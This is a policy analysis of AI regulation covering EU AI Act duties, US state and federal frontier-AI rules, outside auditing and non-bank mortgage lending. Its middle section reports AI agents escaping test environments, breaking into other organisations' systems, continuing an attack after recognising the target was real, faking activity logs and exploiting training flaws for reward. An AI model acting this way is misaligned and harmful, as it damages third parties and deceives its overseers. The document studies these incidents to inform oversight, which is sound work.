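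### A bank and a chatbot built on the same model

Suppose a developer sells access to a model with systemic risk. A bank uses it to score loan applicants, and a start-up uses it for a wellbeing chatbot.

| Company | Main duties | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Document and test the model, reduce systemic risks, inform the companies that build on it | The Commission |
| The bank, if it buys a finished scoring tool | Follow the instructions, oversee and monitor the tool, keep logs, assess effects on rights | Usually the national financial supervisor |
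| The bank, if it builds the tool itself | All of the bank's duties above, plus the provider's tests and documentation | Usually the national financial supervisor |
| The start-up | Tell users they are talking to an AI, mark generated content, avoid banned practices | A national authority |

A bank that buys a tool can later become its provider. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, this happens if the bank puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. For example, a bank that bought a chatbot for drafting letters and then let staff use it to score applicants would be responsible for the full set of tests and documents, even though it did not build the software.

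The omnibus specified that the original provider must help by handing over enough documentation, disclosing known limitations and failures, and giving access for testing. A known tendency to agree with users would be one of those failures. But the original provider has none of these duties if it has clearly said that its system is not to be turned into a high-risk one, and a sentence in the terms of use might be enough.

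If the bank builds its tool on a rented model, the bank and the model's developer must agree in writing on the information and technical access the bank needs to comply, and either can face a fine for failing to do so. American bank validators have no comparable right. Even under the EU rule, a developer could refuse to supply the bank at all.

Teichmann describes some uncertainty about when a company that trains a model further becomes the provider of a new model. The Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest a rough threshold of one third of the computing used to train the original. A bank that fine-tunes a frontier model on its own letters would use far less.

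The Act requires much less of the start-up. Its chatbot must not manipulate people harmfully or exploit their vulnerabilities, but the company does not have to test for either before launch. If the start-up sold the app as a treatment for depression, the app would become a medical device and probably high-risk, so in Europe too its status depends partly on how it is advertised. Adding a voice feature could also make it high-risk, because the high-risk list includes software that infers emotions from someone's voice but not from typed words.

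The developer's duties apply to the model wherever it is used, so they give the start-up's users some protection, though how much is uncertain. A developer looking for large-scale dangers, such as help with weapons, could easily miss what the model says to a despairing person hours into a conversation.

### Military use and research before release

The Act does not apply to AI systems marketed or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*. This exclusion covers both companies and governments. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24* explains that the EU treaties leave national security to member states and that international law already governs defence. Military software that proposes targets is therefore outside the Act, even though a mistake could kill far more people than a bad loan score.

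The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion, so a system that an army shares with a civilian agency must meet the Act's requirements for its civilian use. In policing, national security is hard to separate from public security, and an article on Verfassungsblog, a site about constitutional law, warns that this difficulty creates legal uncertainty.

The Act also exempts research, development and prototyping before release, according to the European Commission's *Scope and objectives*. The definition of a general-purpose model in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51* makes the same exception. A developer that uses an unreleased model to write code and run experiments for the next one could argue that it has no duties yet for the model it is using.

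The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model also counts as being on the market if its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. The exception for purely internal processes does not cover models with systemic risk. On that reading, a company might already have duties for a frontier model that its engineers rely on every day, at least if they use it in the EU. This matters for the Commission's inquiries into AI agents that got out of developers' test environments.

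### Too heavy for some sectors, too trusting of providers

Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act overregulates and places too heavy a burden on high-risk systems, and that the omnibus delayed the duties without fixing this. She is right that most of the duties survived the delay. The same requirements also suit some sectors better than others. An explanation of how software reached its answer can help a doctor check a diagnosis, but a passenger in a self-driving car has no time to read one before the car brakes.

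Lawmakers accepted part of this criticism. The omnibus moved machinery out of the main high-risk rules and requires the Commission to write equivalent ones into machinery law by August 2028. By August 2027 the Commission must also specify where other product laws already protect people equally well, so that companies can skip the duplicated requirements. The EU is partly returning to regulation by sector. Older product rules may not cover faults peculiar to AI, such as unpredictable behaviour, so the omnibus requires the replacements to give a consistent level of protection.

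The omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component. Software used solely for convenience or efficiency no longer counts, and whether software has a safety function depends on the purpose its provider states. This resembles the FDA's treatment of wellness products, except that in the EU, software whose failure would endanger people's health or safety is a safety component whatever its provider says it is for.

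Uses missing from the list have no such backstop, and for the listed uses, a company with money at stake makes the first decision. How companies will behave is still unknown because the high-risk duties have not started. The evidence on compliance so far is mostly about late standards, guidelines and authorities. The omnibus describes the burden on companies as heavier than expected, but it relies partly on consultations with the businesses that would bear it.

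From December 2027, the EU database should show how many providers claim the exception. It will omit companies that decided their product was not on the list, since they have nothing to register.

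## Rules for frontier developers and the incidents that fall outside every sector

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests. No bank, hospital or armed force was using the models at the time, so none of the sector rules described so far applied. The incidents show what the law can do about dangers that arise while a model is still inside the company that trained it.

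### What the companies disclosed

On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had left an isolated test environment and entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could attack software, so it had switched off safeguards that it applies to its public products. The models entered Hugging Face's systems to get answers to the test that were held there. Hugging Face's security team had detected the intrusion and begun to contain it by the time OpenAI got in touch.

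OpenAI's technical report in August described more damage. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also reached a customer of Modal Labs, another company, and read 956 secrets stored on OpenAI's own systems. A monitoring tool had alerted OpenAI on 27 June, but the staff on call decided the test could continue. A month earlier, another team had seen agents using the internet without permission.

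OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to real systems, which belonged to three organisations. In the most serious case, Claude reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's production data. Anthropic had managed to contact two of the three organisations by 30 July, and neither had noticed anything.

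In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident, which dated from January and was in a set of records the first search had missed. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident when it gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately switched on, which was its normal practice at the time. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI no longer allows internet access by default. Meta has also disclosed incidents, and Reuters has linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, according to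 the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

OpenAI's models found their own way out of a closed environment, whereas Anthropic's models already had internet access because their environment was misconfigured, although their instructions described it as a simulation with no connection. Anthropic therefore regards its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a model failure. That is partly fair, but one of its models, Opus 4.7, recognised in all four of its runs that the company it was attacking was real and continued the attack. Anthropic's newest model stopped when it reached the same conclusion.

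OpenAI found that its training may have made the problem worse. In one training run, models sometimes earned rewards after exploiting flaws in their environment instead of doing the task as intended. This kind of fault is present in the model before any customer uses it.

An outside inspector could easily have missed the Anthropic cases. They occurred in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, so an inspector who read 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of finding even one. To find them, the inspector would have needed access to all the records, and software to search them.

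### Why no sector was responsible

Sector regulators' powers depend on what somebody does with a product. An examiner could have questioned a bank if its refund agent had broken into another company, and a medical device maker would have had to tell the FDA if its device had harmed a patient. The OpenAI and Anthropic tests involved no product in use and no deployer to question. Hugging Face was involved only because it held the answers to a test.

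A model can also be more dangerous during development than after release, because developers switch off safeguards in these tests to measure everything the model can do. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what Claude did.

The incidents happened because frontier developers were testing for dangerous abilities, on a large scale and mostly without any legal duty to do so. They are therefore not evidence that developers test too little, and the voluntary testing counts against the idea that companies test only when a regulator can make them. The companies failed to contain and monitor their tests adequately, and nobody outside had the authority to inspect the containment or the monitoring. A law that only required more tests of this kind could make such incidents more frequent.

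### Which authorities could act

The European Commission has the most direct power, because the EU's AI Act places duties on developers of the most capable models, whatever the models are used for. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the Commission was looking into both companies. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), both had voluntarily handed over documents, but the Commission's AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said its requests to developers covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

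*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or slip to January. The Commission wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any organisations in the EU. Its spokesperson said only that it was still assessing the companies' replies.

The Act exempts research before release, and some lawyers argue that the Commission therefore cannot act on the incidents, which happened during tests. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The case for such a failure seems stronger for models that were already on the market, because their developers had a continuing duty to assess and reduce risks. OpenAI contrasted GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the Hugging Face breach, with a "pre-release model",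 which suggests that Sol was already public. If the lawyers are right, the Act is weakest for the unreleased model, which played the largest part in the breach and which OpenAI says it never intended to release.

Timing may also be a problem, because the Commission could not enforce developers' duties until 2 August 2026, after the breaches that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July.

In the United States, mostly state prosecutors responded. California's attorney general announced an investigation into the OpenAI breach, Alabama's subpoenaed the company, and others asked it to preserve documents. A campaign group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. The group wants a court order to keep OpenAI and its agents out of other people's systems, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*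 (Liu, 2026). OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit" but accepted that the breach was serious.

All of these actions rely on general law. None of the American officials has a standing right to inspect a developer's tests before something goes wrong.

### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's law for frontier developers, SB 53, has been in effect since January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using over 10^26 operations, as McKay explained in *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements*. The EU presumes systemic risk at a tenth of that amount of computing. Companies must publish their safety protocols and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days.

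They must also regularly send the office their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, according to the law firm O'Melveny. This is one of the few American rules about what happens inside a developer. But developers make the assessments themselves, and SB 53 does not require an outside audit.

OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face breach under California's SB 53. A state official told legislators on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold". The law covers a short list of incidents, such as those involving death, injury or dangerous deception by a model, and it excludes deception during an evaluation meant to provoke it. Yet OpenAI's agents faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local's account of an independent investigation.

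An exception for tests makes sense, because testers provoke bad behaviour on purpose and would otherwise have to report it every day. But the exception should end when the effects reach somebody outside the test. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in Congress, has the same gap. It would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models on government orders, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that they would have to report only incidents that happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The draft dates from 13 July, just before the breach became public.

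The public cannot easily check whether SB 53 works, because the California Legislature exempted incident reports and risk assessments from the state's public records law. Legislators and the governor can see the incident reports, but possibly with trade secrets removed (CalMatters, 2025). The Office of Emergency Services will publish its first summary in 2027. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

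An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. The bill's author, Scott Wiener, believes it would have covered the OpenAI breach. He was running for Congress when he said so, but auditors plausibly would have asked why staff let the test continue after the June alert. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and now wants the state to strengthen SB 53.

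New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large frontier developers to publish safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, will oversee the developers whether or not any bank uses their models.

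### Federal attempts to override the states

The Trump administration wants Congress to override many state AI laws, but no comprehensive federal law exists yet to replace them. Ro Khanna, a Democrat who opposed SB 1047, prefers federal regulation. He has called for an institute to regulate reinforcement learning, the reward-based training he blames for the OpenAI incident.

Anthropic drafted a federal bill, which leaked in October. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) that the bill would override so much state law that passing it might be no better than passing nothing. The main risk of a federal override is that Congress would cancel SB 53 and the RAISE Act without imposing equivalent duties. Those laws are modest, but without them the United States would have almost no rules written for frontier developers.

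### Executive Order 14409

President Trump's main measure on frontier models is an order of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order required agencies to develop a classified benchmark, or standard test, of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

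Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a covered model to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure, and may work with officials to choose those partners. The order says that this part does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the definition is too narrow or if 30 days is too short. The order would also have been a poor way to prevent the Hugging Face breach, because it schedules government access by the date of a planned release and OpenAI never planned to release the model mainly responsible. OpenAI could have asked officials to assess the model earlier but had no duty to do so.

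The government has intervened even without a licensing law. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities. Because the benchmark is classified and the government has published no standard for such decisions, developers can't easily predict when officials will intervene, and the public can't judge whether an intervention was justified.

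### A promise to let evaluators in

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company follows its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, and said Anthropic was committing to this without waiting for its competitors.

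| Rule or promise | Who is covered | What is checked | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Developers with over $500 million in revenue and models above 10^26 operations | Published protocols, the company's own risk assessments and incident reports | Up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Published protocols and incident reports | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
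| Executive Order 14409 | Developers that volunteer | Cyber abilities, on a classified benchmark | No penalty in the order |
| Anthropic's September promise | Anthropic | Safety practices, incidents and training | Evaluators report it, but can't compel a change |

The comparison with banking is weak on the most important point, because a bank can't dismiss its examiner. SE Gyges, a critic of the plan, argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that Anthropic can revoke any authority held by METR, the non-profit evaluator Amodei named as an example. Gyges added that METR is too small and too close to the people it would check. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees.

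### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has produced some of the most useful outside evidence about a frontier developer. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic judged that its models posed a low risk, as of July, of catastrophic harm through misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that claim for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

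Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

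A model's limited ability is reassuring only until a more capable model arrives. In November, METR published a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), about AI that speeds up AI research. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

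METR's access varied between these projects. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, though it did neither. For the November review, METR saw a good deal of other private data. But METR disclosed in a companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. That is a legitimate reason, but the redactions mean readers have to rely on METR's judgement for much of the argument.

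OpenAI set narrower terms when METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigated the Hugging Face breach. The groups could examine only 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, but OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed, Mission Local reports, not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed or how well it had responded, although a regulator would probably have started with those questions.

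METR's president, Chris Painter, told senators in his September 2026 testimony on AI agent incidents that policymakers need reliable, factual information about what AI systems have been observed to do. They now get much of it because a developer chooses to publish it or give outsiders access.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper led by the policy researcher Miles Brundage, proposes a common scale for how much confidence an audit can give. The scale has four AI Assurance Levels, from AAL-1 to AAL-4. At higher levels, auditors need deeper access to unpublished company information and rely less on the company's word.

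At AAL-1, auditors examine particular AI systems for a limited time and depend a good deal on what the developer gives them. At AAL-2, they would see more of the company's private information and examine how the company works as well as its individual systems. AAL-3 moves closer to continuous checking. AAL-4 is meant to give reliable answers even if the company tries to deceive the auditors, so they would need continuous access and independent ways to verify its records. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

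The scale helps show what an audit can't detect. METR's October review relied on a single document, so METR could test Anthropic's reasoning but not whether the company had left something out. In the Hugging Face case, a short examination of the model might have revealed its hacking skill, but discovering that staff had let a test continue after a warning would have required internal logs and interviews. Embedded evaluators of the kind Amodei proposed could in principle reach the middle of the scale, if Anthropic gave them enough access.

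In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, argues that talk of auditing is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Companies report results on alignment tests, but training may simply have taught their models to do well on those tests, whereas a bank validator can at least compare a forecast with the year's defaults.

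Her objection applies less to ordinary security. An auditor can check whether a test environment has an internet connection, or whether someone investigated an alert, without a theory of machine motives. Anthropic said that carefully checking the connections before its tests, and monitoring the tests as they ran, would have helped it find its own problem sooner.

### Regulating uses or regulating developers

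Most of the rules for banks and medical devices apply to a particular use of AI. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, argues for regulating the large companies that develop frontier models. The rules would apply to a company because of something like its spending on AI research and development, rather than the purpose of one product or the computing that went into one model.

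The argument for basing rules on a developer's spending is partly practical. Rules on uses can burden thousands of businesses, many of them small, and still miss dangers in how a developer trains, protects and uses its models internally. Rules based on training compute go out of date as methods improve. A spending threshold would cover a few rich companies and exempt start-ups.

The Hugging Face breach fits this argument. It involved one model that was apparently public and another that OpenAI never meant to sell. The causes included the test environment, the response to an alert and possibly the training. A regulator responsible for the company could have examined all of this, including parts that a regulator responsible for one use, or even one model, would have missed.

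Regulating developers would not remove the need for rules on how AI is used. A good model can still fail in a particular product, so hospitals and banks would have to keep testing their own applications.

Critics worry about cost and lost innovation. Executive Order 14409 begins by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation", and at a Senate hearing on 30 September senators disagreed over whether slowing AI down would give China the lead. Caution does slow development. After the breach, OpenAI accepted controls that slowed its research, paused some model work and delayed the release of its Astra model. Capable models also help defenders, and Hugging Face used AI agents in its response to the attack.

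These objections are strongest against licensing, which might delay a useful model for months. They are much weaker against a duty to report breaches, secure test environments and let inspectors see the records, since a developer could do all three without needing approval to release a model. OpenAI's pause also suggests that poor containment can be expensive.

Deciding which companies to cover is harder. A spending threshold would miss a small company that built a dangerous model cheaply by copying a larger one, and it would cover a rich company that spent billions on harmless AI research. SB 53's test of revenue and computing power would also miss the small company. A classified benchmark comes closer to measuring danger but is hard for outsiders to challenge. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by applying a size threshold only to costly duties, such as audits, and requiring every developer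 to report when its agents break into someone else's systems.

Some people would rather rely on liability. Josh Hawley, the Republican senator who chaired the hearing, said "if you break it, you pay for it". Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that he is preparing a bill to make technology companies liable for attacks by their agents. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the hearing that existing laws may offer some ways to hold developers responsible. Liability needs no threshold because it applies to whoever causes the damage, and it lets companies decide how to prevent that damage.

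But existing law may not fit an agent that acts without instructions. Executive Order 14409 directs prosecutors to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers. The main federal hacking law generally requires intent, and OpenAI did not ask its agents to attack Hugging Face. Civil claims may be easier to bring, but a company can't sue over a breach it never discovers, and the first two organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing. In a catastrophe, the damage could also exceed everything the developer owns.

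Liability for large damages could also discourage companies from looking for incidents. Anthropic found its incidents by searching its own records and then told the organisations affected. A strict duty to report would help only if companies lost more by hiding a breach than by admitting it. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of that revenue, and the share shrinks as revenue grows.

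## Mortgage lending and the shift to less regulated firms

Strict rules for one kind of firm can push business towards firms that the rules don't cover. The evidence for this in health apps was mostly about how companies described their products. In the United States, much mortgage lending moved from banks to other firms after the financial crisis of 2007–2009, and economists have tried to measure how much of the move regulation caused. Those rules had nothing to do with AI, but the case is a useful precedent for the worry that requiring banks to test AI will send AI lending elsewhere.

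### Lenders that take no deposits

A non-bank lender makes loans but does not take deposits. It typically borrows from a bank on a short-term credit line, lends the money to a home buyer, then sells the mortgage and repays the bank. Most American home loans end up in securities guaranteed by Ginnie Mae, a government corporation, or by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies under federal control.

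Non-banks are not subject to the capital rules that make banks fund part of their lending with shareholders' money. They generally have no federal regulator overseeing their overall safety and soundness, according to GAO's *Nonbank Mortgage Companies* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office. States still license and examine them and can revoke their licences, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) enforces federal consumer law against them, and the three guarantors set financial requirements for using their programmes. By October 2025, 15 states had wholly or partly adopted model financial standards, or comparable ones, for non-banks that collect mortgage payments.

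Non-banks made 51% of the loans in the guaranteed securities in 2014 and 76% in 2024. Their share of the whole market is lower, at 59.2% of the money lent in 2025, slightly less than in 2024 (S&P Global, 2026). The two largest mortgage lenders, UWM and Rocket, are non-banks, and each lends considerably more than JPMorgan Chase, the largest bank in the market.

### Separating regulation from technology

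Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2017) asked how much of this growth came from rules on banks and how much from better technology. The final version of their paper, *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks*, appeared in the *Journal of Financial Economics* in 2018. They use "shadow bank" to mean a lender that takes no deposits.

The study used the loan records that most American lenders must file with the government and data on loans bought by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. It sorted lenders into banks and non-banks, and counted a non-bank as a "fintech" lender if nearly all of its application process took place online without human involvement. The non-bank share of new mortgages rose from roughly 30% in 2007 to roughly 50% in 2015.

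The economists studied four pressures on banks in those years:

- Banks had to build up more capital.
- New rules made it more expensive for banks to own mortgage servicing rights.
- Banks faced lawsuits over their earlier mortgage lending.
- The Office of Thrift Supervision closed in 2011, and many of its lenders came under the stricter OCC.

The rule on servicing rights shows how large such a cost can be. A lender that sells a mortgage often keeps the right to collect the payments for a fee, and this right is an asset. If a bank needs capital equal to 10% of its risk-weighted assets, $100 of servicing rights weighted at 250% requires $25 of capital. Above a certain threshold, banks had to deduct the rights from their capital entirely, so each additional $100 of rights reduced their capital by $100. Non-banks did not face this rule.

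Each pressure affected some banks more than others, and those banks did more of their lending in some counties than in others. This made it possible to estimate the effect by comparing counties, a method called difference-in-differences. If, for example, the non-bank share rose by 25 percentage points in a county where heavily affected banks made most of the loans in 2008, and by 15 points in a county where they made few, the 15 points would be an estimate of what would have happened anyway, since better lending websites should have helped non-banks in both. The other ten points would be the estimated effect of the pressure on banks.

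In all four comparisons, banks cut their lending more where they faced more pressure, and non-banks made up only part of the lost lending.

County comparisons can't explain the national total, because a rule that affected every county equally would leave no difference to measure. The economists therefore built a model in which borrowers choose among banks, ordinary non-banks and fintech lenders. Ordinary non-banks use much the same technology as banks but face lighter rules, so the economists attribute the business they took from banks largely to regulation. Fintech lenders face the same rules as ordinary non-banks, so the economists attribute their additional growth to technology. In the published version, regulation accounts for about 60% of non-bank growth and technology for about 30%. In the 2017 draft, the figures were 55% and 35%.

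### What could be wrong with the estimate

The comparison of counties works only if the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. That is doubtful, because banks with many bad loans were more likely to be sued and to need capital, and bad loans were most common where house prices had crashed. Even without any new rule, non-banks might have gained in those places because the local banks were damaged or cautious. The finding is more credible because four different pressures gave the same result, but all four tended to affect lenders that had done a lot of mortgage business before the crash.

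Bowman (2026), in *Revitalizing Bank Mortgage Lending, One Step with Basel*, notes that banks' market share in 2008 was a bit high by historical standards because some large non-banks had just gone out of business. Part of the non-banks' later growth was therefore a recovery, which researchers who start their data in 2008 could mistake for an effect of regulation.

Technology and regulation are also hard to separate because the lenders in a 2018 study cited by GAO, which let borrowers complete an application entirely online, were all non-banks. With no similar bank for comparison, nobody can tell how much these lenders' growth also depended on lighter rules. The finding that regulation pushed lending out of banks is fairly convincing, but the 60% figure is a rough estimate.

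### Later evidence on how far lending moves

*Fraud Litigation and FHA Mortgage Lending* supports the main finding. It examines loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), many of which go to people with small down payments. The Justice Department accused many of the largest lenders of fraud and won more than $5.4 billion in settlements. The banks it had targeted, and similar banks, then abruptly left the FHA market. FHA lending fell by 19% in heavily affected areas. Smaller non-banks with worse records of misconduct replaced part of the lost lending.

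Non-banks have not replaced banks everywhere. *Beyond the Balance Sheet Model of Banking* (Buchak et al., 2024) examines "jumbo" mortgages, which are too large for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy. A lender often has to keep such a loan on its own books, which is easier for a bank with deposits. Banks kept well over 80% of this market. The non-bank share drops sharply at the size limit, whereas it should decline gradually as loans get larger if banks were strong there only because rich borrowers prefer them. The lighter rules for non-banks were the same on both sides of the limit, so they evidently weren't enough to move lending to non-banks when the loans were hard to sell.

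*The Secular Decline of Traditional Banking* (2024), by the same economists, finds that the share of lending to households and firms that banks kept on their own books fell from 55% in the 1970s to 33% in 2023. It attributes most of the decline to changes in what borrowers wanted as markets for debt securities grew, and gives bank regulation a secondary role. This is compatible with the mortgage study, which covers one kind of loan over eight years of unusually rapid rule-making, but it is a reason not to assume that regulation is behind every move away from banks.

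Whether the shift did harm is disputed. The economist Cochrane (2017) pointed out that banks have strict rules because they fund themselves with deposits and short-term debt, which savers and investors can withdraw in a panic. He argued that the shift may be an improvement if other firms can make mortgages without such funding. However, many non-banks depend on short-term credit lines, and GAO warns that lenders may tighten or cancel these in a downturn. Borrowers' experience is also mixed. In 2024, non-banks made over 70% of mortgages to Black and Hispanic borrowers, compared with about 65% of those to White and Asian borrowers. But during the pandemic, borrowers who made their payments to a bank were more likely to be allowed to postpone them.

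In February 2026, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, cited the 2018 study as evidence for easing the capital rules on servicing rights. She proposed ending the deduction but keeping the 250% weight, and asked for comments on the weight. Banking and housing groups were still objecting to it in June (Wolak, 2026, *Banking, housing finance groups urge Basel III capital rule changes*), and regulators had not finished the rules by late August. Regulators could also narrow the gap by setting stricter requirements for non-banks, and GAO has recommended closer monitoring of their finances.

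### Who must check an AI that decides on mortgages

Non-banks that use AI to decide on mortgages have many of the same legal duties as banks, but not the same guidance on checking models.

| Requirement in December 2026 | Bank | Non-bank mortgage lender |
|---|---|---|
| No intentional discrimination | Yes | Yes |
| Specific reasons for refusing a loan | Yes | Yes |
| Examination | Federal bank regulators, and state regulators for state-chartered banks | State regulators, with the CFPB for consumer law |
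| Model inventory and independent validation | Non-binding guidance (SR 26-2), mainly for banks above $30 billion and not for generative AI | No equivalent federal guidance |
| AI policies as a condition of selling loans to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac | Yes | Yes |

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that refuses a loan to tell the applicant the main reasons, such as high debts relative to income. Saying that the score was too low isn't enough, so the lender needs a way to check which facts led its model to refuse the loan.

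Another incentive to test AI models has weakened for both kinds of lender. Under the "effects test", a lender could be liable for a neutral practice that disproportionately harmed a protected group, even if it did not intend to discriminate. An AI model can cause such harm without receiving data on race, for example by relying heavily on postcodes, and a lender would normally discover this only by comparing results across groups. The CFPB removed the effects test from its rules under the Act from 21 July 2026. The agency had already stopped using it in supervision and enforcement, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

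KPMG notes that the ban on intentional discrimination remains. The consumer law centre NCLC objects that the CFPB abandoned 50 years of consistent interpretation, and Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* says it is unclear whether courts will accept the change. Home loans are also covered by a separate law, the Fair Housing Act, under which the Supreme Court in 2015 accepted disparate-impact claims, which can challenge unequal results without proof of intent. A careful mortgage lender therefore still has reason to test for unequal results.

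Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac have introduced their own AI requirements. Freddie Mac's took effect on 3 March 2026, according to National Mortgage News' *Freddie Mac issues updates mandating AI governance*. Fannie Mae's followed on 6 August and cover AI run by a lender's vendors and subcontractors as well as by the lender itself, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Fannie Mae AI Governance Deadline Arrives Aug. 6* (2026). Lenders must have policies and procedures for managing AI risk, as Orrick's *Fannie Mae issues AI and machine learning governance framework* (2026) explains. A written policy does not guarantee a good test, but Best Law Firms' *Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac Set New AI Standards for Mortgage Lenders* describes the requirements as a direct condition of a lender's ability to sell its loans. They have more force than SR 26-2 in that respect, because few non-banks could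 stay in business without selling loans.

### When model checks could push lending out of banks

There is no direct evidence that lenders have moved AI work to other firms to avoid model checks. The British survey found that banks are buying more AI from outside, but a bank remains responsible for how it uses a model it buys, and a lack of skill or time to build one is reason enough to buy. The mortgage study doesn't show deliberate avoidance either. Banks reduced their lending and other firms took the customers, which can happen without anyone planning to escape a rule.

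The mortgage precedent applies to model checks only if they raise banks' costs substantially. If a bank spends $1 million a year checking a model that decides on $2 billion of loans, the checks cost 0.05% of the lending, which is unlikely to drive the bank out of the business. For a bank that lends $50 million, the same work would cost 2% of the lending, which might. But small banks are expected to do little under SR 26-2, which, unlike the capital rules, is not binding. The rule on servicing rights could quadruple the capital a bank needed for an extra $100 of them. Model checks probably create a much smaller cost gap between banks and less regulated firms, and that gap shrank further in April 2026.

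Customers must also have a close substitute. An ordinary mortgage from Rocket is much the same to a borrower as one from a bank, and the lender can sell it just as easily. Many personal loans are similarly interchangeable, but jumbo mortgages and business loans that depend on a banker's knowledge of the firm are less so. Some online lenders have a partner bank make the loan, so the bank's supervisor can still ask about the model.

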